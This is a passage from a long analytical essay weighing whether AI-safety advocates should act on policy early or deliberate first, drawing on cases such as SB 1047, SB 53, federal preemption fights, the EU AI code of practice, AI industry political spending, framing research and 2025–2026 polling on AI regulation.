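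The most specific warning came from OpenAI's own history. In Hoffman's account, writers such as Nick Bostrom persuaded Musk of the case for AI risk, and he decided he had to do something and helped found OpenAI. Someone who hears that AI may determine humanity's future can easily conclude that they should be the one to build it, so warning more people about AI risk might produce more competitors.

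The other danger was ridicule. In 2017 a reader of Hoffman's essay wrote that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks". Another reader, who had worked at a machine-learning company, disagreed and said colleagues there took it seriously as a problem for the distant future. Either way, far fewer eminent people would have signed the same sentence in 2017 than did in 2023.

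Defenders can fairly claim this as a benefit of waiting, but strategy research probably had little to do with the change. AI had improved, and senior researchers had noticed.

Taken literally, the strict version forbids the statement too. Carrick Flynn's softer version might have allowed it, since he made exceptions for a few robust recommendations. Anyone who defends the strict version but wants to allow the statement would need to explain why the possibility of encouraging new laboratories did not count.

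The weighted version of the argument supports the sentence fairly easily, because the sentence did not call for a licensing law or a new agency, so nobody could lock in a bad policy by agreeing with it. For the same reason, the sentence could not do much good until somebody proposed a policy.

After the statement came out, politicians could cite a short text signed by famous people. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Britain that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. The statement may deserve some of the credit, but the British prime minister had met the heads of the same three laboratories six days before the statement came out, and their joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats.

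The warning also let the laboratory heads present themselves as responsible while they went on building the technology they had warned about, and it attracted an unknown number of investors and founders. Still, this is the critics' best case among the four, because the strict version of the argument rules out a warning that probably did some good and caused no known large harm. It isn't a problem for the weighted version, under which the organisers should have gone ahead.

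### SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules and caused severe damage.

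Opponents warned that the bill would drive companies out of California and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Others objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. People in AI safety already worried that early laws would make the subject partisan or lock in bad rules.

The strict version of the argument is meant to prevent actions like passing a state law. Such a law binds people who did not agree to it, legislators may be slow to repeal it, and other states may copy its mistakes. The strategy was also unclear in 2024.

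But it was clearer than before. Several of the bill's ideas resemble goals that Muehlhauser had tentatively recommended the year before, including testing, incident reporting and a way to shut a model down quickly. The legislative process also provided some of the deliberation that the strict version requires. Wiener narrowed the bill several times in response to objections, including Anthropic's.

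The choice between acting and waiting is harder for the bill than for the letter or the statement. A bad law would probably have done more lasting damage than a bad letter. Waiting would have delayed the bill by at least one legislative session, and how much that mattered depended on how fast AI would progress. In early 2024 informed people disagreed widely about that, so they could reasonably have disagreed about whether to introduce the bill.

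The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of academics to advise the state, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. The law took effect in January 2026. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's.

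This sequence counts against one of the defenders' main fears, that a failed campaign leaves the next one worse off. After Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, Wiener tried again with a weaker one and won within a year. Between the veto and the win, experts produced the study that a cautious strategist would have wanted before the first bill. Newsom commissioned that study because he was vetoing the bill.

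A defender of the argument could reply that if Wiener had started with a study and a transparency bill, California might have had SB 53 a year earlier and without the fight over SB 1047. The defender could also say that the fight may have hardened opposition to audits, and that a patient campaign could have won them in 2026.

Passing a law doesn't show that it did good. SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they do but lets them train whatever they like. Its main benefit would be preventing an accident because someone acted on a report or a whistleblower's warning, and it would be hard to tell if this had already happened.

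### Why outcomes settle so little

Each case is hard to judge because we don't know what would have happened otherwise. Whether founding OpenAI did harm depends on what DeepMind would have done with its lead and whether somebody else would have started a rival in 2016. We would also need to know how governments would have reacted to GPT-4 without the March letter to say that the letter did good. People fill these gaps with their existing beliefs about AI, so both sides find support in the same history.

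Even if everyone agreed on the outcomes, the outcomes would be weak evidence about whether the decisions were right. The licensing campaign in the worked example goes well 70% of the time, but the group should still wait if any harm would be permanent, the study is good and little is lost in the interim. If the group campaigned at once, it would probably succeed, and its members would probably conclude that they had been right to ignore calls for caution. Four independent gambles with the same odds would all succeed about one time in four.

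Bad results can also mislead, because a group may have excellent reasons to act and still be unlucky. So the founders of OpenAI deserve more criticism for a risk they could have foreseen in 2015, such as a race with DeepMind, than for a corporate conversion ten years later that few people could have predicted in any detail.

The four famous cases are also a selective sample, because "every initiative that mattered" can only refer to initiatives that somebody launched. They cannot show whether more of the initiatives people abandoned before launch were good or bad.

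Altman's letter on regulation shows how little trace a postponed initiative leaves. In June 2015 he and Musk agreed to hold it back, and outsiders know this because their emails came out in a later lawsuit between them. Most decisions to wait are never revealed this way. It's also impossible to say whether an early call for regulation from the two founders would have helped, and anyone comparing action with restraint would need to know that.

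Funders and advisers could build a better record by writing down which projects they discourage, why, and what they expect to happen if nobody goes ahead. After some years, they could check whether other people launched similar projects and how those turned out. The comparison would be rough, because people who ignore advice differ from those who take it, but both sides would learn more from it than from another argument about OpenAI.

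### Odds close to even

Karnofsky suspects that better records would not fully solve the problem. In the interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether people working on well-defined AI safety projects could now be about 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said. He thinks the odds will move closer to even as people discover more considerations.

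He gave examples from work that sounds benign. Research on keeping AI systems honest might draw people to a method that fails when another would have worked. It might succeed and make companies overconfident, or help a small group seize power. A safety researcher might annoy the wrong person. Almost any policy either concentrates power or disperses it, and both carry serious dangers.

Karnofsky judged projects by their effects on the whole future, over billions of years. Wiblin thought that over 20 to 50 years some technical work had reached odds of about 60 to 40, though most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky largely accepted that a narrower goal allows more confidence. He also said he was excited to work on AI safety, so he did not mean the remark as a reason to stop.

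If he is right, the strict version has a serious problem, because it would never let anyone act. A project with a 49% chance of doing harm can hardly count as safe, and further study would move the odds closer to even, so the strategy would never become clear enough.

The effect on the weighted version depends on what a study can find out. Suppose a project would be worth +10 or −10, with odds of 51 to 49. Acting now is worth 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2. If a year's study could give the right answer 80% of the time, and the delay kept 80% of the payoffs, waiting would be worth

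0.8 × (0.51 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.49 × 0.2 × 10) = 2.48,

before any interim cost. With such even odds, good information is worth far more than the project is on present evidence. But if the study teaches the group nothing, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the group should act now. Karnofsky's pessimism about reaching firm conclusions points towards the second case. His remark sounds like support for deliberating first, yet it undermines the hope that deliberation will pay off.

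Wiblin also suggested that if the field doubled everything it was doing, the chance of a good result would surely be better than even. Karnofsky agreed that it probably would, because random variation matters less as the number of projects grows. With a hundred independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of helping, the total effect is positive about 54% of the time. With ten thousand, it is positive about 98% of the time.

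This is a reason for a large field to act even when no member can be confident about their own work. But it assumes that the projects are of similar size and do not share the same errors. The founding of OpenAI may have had larger effects than hundreds of research papers and briefings combined. If one initiative outweighs all the others, whether the total is good or bad depends on that initiative, and the odds are back at 51 to 49. Averaging therefore works better for modest projects than for the big, visible ones that the deliberation argument was meant for.

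*Quotes* goes further than Karnofsky and expresses doubt that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to call a project good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. This is a problem for the weighted version, which asks people to do that weighing. But it doesn't favor waiting over campaigning, because a group that can't weigh the effects can't tell which is better.

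## What is lost when others set the terms first?

In the worked example, if a failed campaign would do permanent harm and the study is good, the five campaigners should wait unless they would lose more than 2.52 while other people act. The example doesn't show whether the real loss is closer to 0 or to 20.

Critics of deliberating first think the loss is often large. One of them, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, argued this in a long reply to Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), which advised people to wait until the strategic picture was clear.

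### The 2017 reply to Flynn

Flynn's critic agreed that early choices are hard to reverse and that, ideally, people would act only when they were nearly certain. But AI strategy is full of "wicked problems", a planners' term for problems that nobody can define cleanly or solve once and for all. Confidence in most recommendations will therefore stay low however long people study. Meanwhile, delay does harm in several ways:

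- People suffer from the problem while nobody deals with it. The critic's example was the lives lost before the adoption of sanitary standards.
- Other people get their policies adopted, and most of them care less about rigour and human welfare.
- Those people also gain influence. Policymaking depends on informal networks, and officials tend to go back to the advisers they already know.

The worked example already covers the suffering during a delay, because in it a campaign that starts a year late keeps only 80% of its value. The interim loss consists of the policies and influence that other people gain.

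Flynn worried that a bad law would be hard to reverse. His critic extended this reasoning to influence, replying that reputations in a capital city are also hard to change. Being unknown to legislators does a group more lasting harm than losing one vote, because it puts the group at a disadvantage in every vote.

The critic also saw advantages in starting early. The first people to explain AI to policymakers can present it as a safety issue before anyone presents it as a source of national military advantage, and first impressions tend to last. Once a proposal is public, supporters and opponents can both improve it in the years before it becomes law. If mistakes are hard to avoid, it is better to make reversible ones early. The critic admitted that people may not know which mistakes are reversible, and suggested researching that.

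The reply included predictions that AI would not remain neglected for long and that governments would adopt "less considered policy" if strategists did nothing. China had just published a national AI strategy. Officials in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, but they had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks about AI's strategic importance. The first prediction came true, but the second is harder to check because nobody knows what governments would have done with more advice from strategists.

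The critic wanted the field to ask how much uncertainty it would accept, not to act immediately. This is the weighted version of the deliberation argument, with a high estimate of what is lost by waiting.

### Why a year can matter

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments ignore an issue for years and then act on it suddenly. He drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy.

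Kingdon found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A disaster or a new statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists work on their favourite proposals, often before anyone wants them, and elections change what is politically possible. Major change becomes likely when all three come together, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes soon, because the public loses interest or officials feel they have done enough.

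When a chance to change policy comes, there is rarely time to develop a proposal, so officials use what already exists. Suppose an AI accident shuts down several hospitals, and parliament wants a bill within weeks. If the five campaigners have nothing to offer, ministers may use a draft that a company's lobbyists wrote two years earlier.

This partly supports Flynn, who expected a narrow window and told people to prepare for it. But Kingdon also described a long process of "softening up", in which advocates get officials used to an idea by giving speeches and introducing bills that have no chance of passing. A finished proposal that nobody has heard of will probably fail even when the window is open. Preparation therefore includes some of the public work that people following the strict version of the argument would postpone.

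### Path dependence and an urn

Paul Pierson, another American political scientist, gave path dependence a more exact meaning in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In his account, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive relative to the alternatives. Companies that have hired staff to comply with one licensing law, for example, have a reason to oppose a different law, even a better one. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this because people who gain power can use it to change the rules in their favour, and because it is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed.

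He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could do so at any level, and the earliest draws influence it most.

In the same urn, an extra ball has a much larger effect if it is added early. If the campaigners add one extra red ball at the start, the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. If they wait until the urn holds 100 balls, the expected share rises to only 50.5%.

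But a ball of the wrong colour does just as much damage. Suppose the group is 70% sure that red is the right colour. Adding a red ball at the start then raises the expected share of the right colour by

0.7 × 16.7 − 0.3 × 16.7 = 6.7 percentage points.

Suppose the group could find out the right colour for certain by waiting. If the urn holds six balls by then, adding one is worth 7.1 points, so waiting is slightly better. If it holds seven, adding one is worth 6.3 points, and the group should have acted at once. Path dependence by itself therefore favours neither acting nor waiting, because the better choice depends on whether the group learns faster than the urn fills up.

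### Committees that few people watch

Legislators often leave the details of a law to commissions, agencies and standards committees. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries to study the international bodies that set product and accounting standards. They found that influence went to those who heard about a proposal early and had an effective national organisation to represent them. By the time a draft is public, its drafters have usually made the main choices.

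An early example in AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the United States to win the technological competition with China.

Jason Matheny, who had once worked at Flynn's institute in Oxford, was also on the commission, but his presence did not keep the race out of the report. One member out of fifteen is weak evidence about what a stronger group could have done, but it suggests that membership of such a commission may change less than Flynn's critic hoped.

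### AI as a race with China

The race framing became more prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days of the release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

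This framing makes safety rules harder to defend. If the five campaigners propose a test that takes a month, an opponent can describe it as giving China a month's lead. Some people also think the framing serves the industry. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to win support for building more data centres.

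But the race has not kept safety off the agenda. In September 2026, according to Rapley (2026) in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were about to discuss AI security at the White House. Rapley imagined that Xi might respond to a request for a slowdown by telling Trump to do something about his own AI if he thought it was getting out of control. Liu and Widder expected the two leaders to continue the conversation in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, even describes safety as a new area of competition that Chinese AI companies can no longer easily treat as secondary.

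A government that sees AI as a race may still want safer AI, if only to outdo its rival. The race framing is therefore less harmful than it would be if it excluded safety altogether, but it still makes any rule that slows development harder to pass.

American AI companies also helped to write the terms of their own oversight. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Safety advocates had asked for audits for years, and California dropped them from SB 53 in 2025. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so nobody can legally force the companies to carry out the audits they promised.

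### Money in elections and lobbying

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another big donor. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

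By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors in both camps had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that conceal their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The study is by Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants stricter rules on political money. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

Federal lobbying costs less but is growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on it between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) shows that Anthropic had already overtaken Nvidia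 in the spring.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the most expensive contest, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

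The industry then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election records a few days before the November vote and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest share of that money was the $4.8 million that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, similarly found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of what went to competitive races supported losing candidates.

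*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the election result to anger over data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of the 41 local and state ballot measures on the subject. The public framed the issue in its own way, which neither the companies nor AI safety strategists had planned. This is evidence against critics' assumption that companies will always set the terms when others stay silent.

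Election results do not show the whole effect of the money, however. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes super PACs that want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A legislator who drops a bill after watching what happened to Bores does not appear in any count of wins and losses. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that the networks on both sides of the debate have also spent money on state elections. White thinks the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress came largely from fear, and that their losses have weakened it. The same may be true of the AI groups.

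### The fight over state laws

In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. This matters for AI safety because the states have passed most of the relevant laws, including California's SB 53, and a single act of Congress could override them.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, after governors, child-safety groups and many others objected.

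This is one of the best examples for the critics. The vote had a date, and a study finished in 2026 would have come too late to inform it. If everyone who opposed the ban had spent the year deliberating, states might have lost the power to act for a decade. Strategists who value keeping options open had a strong reason to speak up, even if they did not know which state laws were best.

The administration tried other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the sequence:

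- On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some federal broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

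None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can override state law in this way. But in May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits mattered, since the governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

Congress may still settle the question. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and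 incident reporting. After Democrats won the House, Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules.

A few words in a bill could determine whether it sets a floor or a ceiling, and so whether SB 53 and similar laws could grow stronger. The five campaigners would already need to know the people writing the bill, but their study might not end until after it had passed.

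### Who wrote Europe's detailed rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 but left much of the detail for others to write. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. More than 1,000 participants contributed, and the Commission published the code in July 2025.

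Safety researchers had a large part in this. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair. The Centre began inside the Oxford institute where Flynn worked. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to assess several severe risks, including loss of human control over AI.

Both sides can claim this as evidence. Flynn had told people to build expertise and get into influential positions, and some of his institute's alumni and successors were ready when the Commission needed experts. But they did what his critic had recommended and wrote detailed rules while many of the strategic questions in his essay were still open.

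Companies had influence too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained that the largest AI developers got their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had less access. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

European standards bodies write the detailed requirements for AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so the people who write the standard largely decide what the law requires. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half the members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. The work is slow and usually unpaid, and companies can afford to have people do it for years.

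A single knowledgeable person on the standards committee might do a lot about this, while a television campaign would do little. Joining a committee is a low-profile action, so it is compatible with even the strict version of the deliberation argument. A group can therefore keep its public campaign on hold and still avoid some of the losses from waiting.

### The defenders' answer

Defenders can reply that this history lists what other people did, which is different from what anyone lost by waiting. The loss from waiting includes only what the group could have prevented.

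Suppose a harmful framing would do 50 units of damage, five times as much as the licensing campaign could gain. If the group's presence this year would make that framing 6 percentage points less likely, the expected interim loss from waiting is 3 units, and the group should act now. If its presence would make a difference of only 2 points, the expected loss is 1 unit, and the group should wait for the good study. We can infer from the $180 million and the Senate vote that the stakes are high, but not how much five people could change the likelihood of a harmful framing.

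There are reasons to think the number is small for the race framing. China's strategy and Putin's remarks were already drawing officials' attention in 2017, when AI safety had few advocates in any capital. DeepSeek's release would have alarmed senators no matter who had briefed them. Two large rival states have military and commercial reasons to treat a powerful technology as a contest, and companies that want public support have reasons to encourage them.

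The number could even be negative. Flynn's list of open questions included "attention hazards", the danger that drawing attention to something makes people misuse it. Warnings about AI may encourage governments to race, as they may have encouraged people to found new laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it would be very dangerous, and that the United States therefore had to build it before China did.

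Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the word as a warning about AI. In September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. An advocate who had taught officials the word in 2017 would have won the contest over terms but gained little for safety.

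The industry's spending may also be partly a response to safety campaigns. Leading the Future appeared a year after the fight over SB 1047, and its most prominent target was a legislator who had written an AI safety law. Without such laws to oppose, its donors might have spent less. A critic therefore cannot attribute all of that spending to safety advocates' silence. The spending does not show that the laws were a mistake, though, because a company has no reason to fight rules that would achieve nothing.

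In 2025 and 2026 they did act, helping to pass state laws, draft the European code and fund candidates. The long restraint that Flynn described came earlier, so these events are only indirect evidence of what was lost through it. They do show what happens when a decision has a fixed date and few authors, and in such cases Flynn's critic has the better argument. Somebody was going to write the European code in 2025, and without Bengio and his colleagues it would probably have been weaker on extreme risks. The critic's claim about framing is much less certain.

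### How to find out

Researchers could test these explanations by checking legislative records for when members of a parliament began to describe AI as a race and which sources they cited. If the language spread after Chinese announcements, safety advocates probably had little to do with it. If members quoted warnings about superintelligence and then asked for more money to build it, the warnings may have made things worse.

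Comparing countries or states would also help, but advocates tend to go where officials are already sympathetic. A legislature with many safety advocates and careful laws may have had careful members to begin with. A fairer comparison would be between offices that received an expert adviser and similar offices that applied but did not get one, if there were too few advisers and the organisers assigned them by lot.

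For laws and standards, researchers could compare early drafts with the texts that companies and campaigners submitted, and see whose wording survived. Matching words would not prove influence, since officials may have wanted the same thing anyway. The evidence would be strongest where an official changed a draft soon after a submission and cited that submission as the reason.

Framing is easier to test by experiment. Someone planning 60 meetings with congressional staff, about as many as Orpheus held, could cover both safety and competition with China in every meeting and toss a coin to decide which to raise first. Six months later, an interviewer who did not know the order could ask the staff what worried them most about AI. With about 30 offices in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more, and could miss smaller ones that still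 mattered. It would also test only the order of the subjects, and many staff have heard about the race with China long before the meeting.

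## How reversible are campaigns, laws and institutions?

Some effects of early actions wear off within weeks, although both sides assume that the effects last. Defenders of deliberating first can use this to answer the charge that their argument forbids everything. If possible harm counts heavily only when it would last, the five campaigners would be free to take many visible steps.

### Two ways for an effect to disappear

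Michael Aird argues in *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* that reversibility is a matter of degree. Nobody can make a past campaign not have happened, so its reversibility depends on how much of its effect would remain if the campaigners came to regret it and changed course.

An effect may fade once the group stops sustaining it, or the group may try to undo it. Aird expects fading to matter more. The ways he could think of to undo a large effect seemed hard or required something objectionable, such as misleading people. The five campaigners could write to the legislators they had alarmed and explain why they now thought the alarm was a mistake, but some legislators would stay alarmed.

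Aird's main example is an issue's salience, meaning how much politicians have it on their minds. He imagines a graph with three curves:

- If the group does nothing, salience follows whatever course it would have taken anyway.
- If the group campaigns and keeps going, salience rises earlier or higher.
- If the group campaigns and then stops, salience rises at first and then drifts back towards where it would have been without a campaign.

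Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of legislators consider AI risk a priority, and that this share would grow by 5 percentage points a year without any campaign. A year of campaigning adds 16 points, and if the campaign then stops, half of its remaining effect disappears each year.

| Years since the start | No campaign | Campaign continues | Campaign stops after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
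| 1 | 15% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% | 29% |
| 4 | 30% | 46% | 32% |

By the fourth year, concern is at 32%, but it would have reached 30% without the campaign. The campaign's effect has therefore shrunk to 2 points, even though concern has barely fallen. Anyone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that one year of campaigning had permanently raised concern to about 30%.

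Aird thinks this is likely for issues whose reality and importance gradually become obvious, and which one community notices before others. AI seems to be such an issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. If concern is growing that fast, an early campaign mostly makes people worry sooner.

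Delay can also be irreversible. It usually only reduces what a group can achieve, but sometimes it removes the option altogether. For example, anyone who waited until after the Senate's vote in July 2025 to oppose the ban on state AI laws would have been too late. Aird thinks conditions for acting get worse more often than they get better, but he suspects that taking all this into account would not change the decision in many cases.

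### How long do changes of opinion last?

Researchers have measured how quickly the effects of news stories fade. In a typical framing experiment, they give people an article that presents an issue in particular terms, then ask for their opinions. *Getting real* did this with 625 people and checked again after one day, one week and two weeks. It found the effects "surprisingly persistent", especially among people who knew a moderate amount about politics.

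Schuck and Hänggli ran a similar experiment with 296 people and followed them for six weeks rather than two. Some participants saw the same frame four times, at the start and then after a day, a week and two weeks. A control group saw it only once. According to a summary in Communication Currents, a single article still had some influence after two weeks but none after six. Repeated exposure still influenced opinions at six weeks, four weeks after the last article. Each group was small, so the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect of the single article.

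Television advertising in the 2000 US presidential election similarly lost most of its persuasive effect quickly, though some lasted at least six weeks. Repeating a frame does not always strengthen it, and when people encounter competing frames, the latest one tends to influence them most.

This is reassuring for the five campaigners if they are worried about one bad television interview, because two months later most viewers' opinions of licensing will probably be about the same as if they had never seen it. But the effect of a good interview will probably fade too, so a group that wants to change public opinion has to keep paying for its campaign, as does a company that wants the public to see AI as a race. Critics who say that whoever speaks first will fix the public's view therefore need better evidence than a general appeal to first impressions.

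But an opinion that lasts three weeks can have permanent results if a vote falls in the second week. A legislator who publicly promises to oppose licensing may keep the promise long after forgetting the interview that prompted it. Nobody has run an experiment close to testing the effect of hearing about a race with China every day for ten years.

How long a message's effect lasts may also depend on its content. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, hypothesised that framing has fleeting effects because it only brings familiar considerations to mind, while the effects of new information last longer. If so, telling legislators a new fact about how companies test their models would do more lasting good than a slogan, though a false claim they believed might also do more lasting harm.

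### Has AI regulation become a party issue?

If a campaign ties an issue to a political party, the effect may not fade, because the party's supporters keep hearing its view. Many people in AI safety have feared that public campaigns would make AI regulation a partisan cause in the United States. Campaigners have been very active since 2023, and several pollsters have asked about regulation.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The other figures in the table come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Fox News and Navigator Research.

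| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| May 2026 | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
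| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

In every 2026 survey in the table, most Republicans chose the more cautious answer. The gap between the parties ranged from 6 to 24 points, but the rows can't show a trend because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew, however, repeated its question about concern. In 2023 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the gap had closed, as Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less. If both trends continued, Democrats would now be clearly more worried, which fits the September 2026 figures.

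Other surveys found more agreement than the researchers expected. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the parties agreed about strict government regulation of AI, although the researchers had expected them to disagree, as they do about regulating business in general. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where large majorities in both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

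The parties disagree more about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if this meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) similarly reports that Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats about limiting environmental damage. About eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

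Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their views of AI companies. According to The Washington Times (2026), the parties held similar views in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of these companies. The change coincided with a new administration that favoured AI development and deregulation, so safety campaigners are not the obvious cause.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats leading 42% to 29% on handling AI. Two weeks earlier, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. In the survey Labow reports, the parties were almost level, and 39% of adults trusted neither.

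These results are evidence against the fear that any public campaign for AI regulation would quickly make it one party's cause. That could still happen, because voters often follow their leaders, and party leaders could divide over how much safety is worth if China does not slow down. But the five campaigners could hardly have prevented that division by keeping quiet.

### Why reputations last longer

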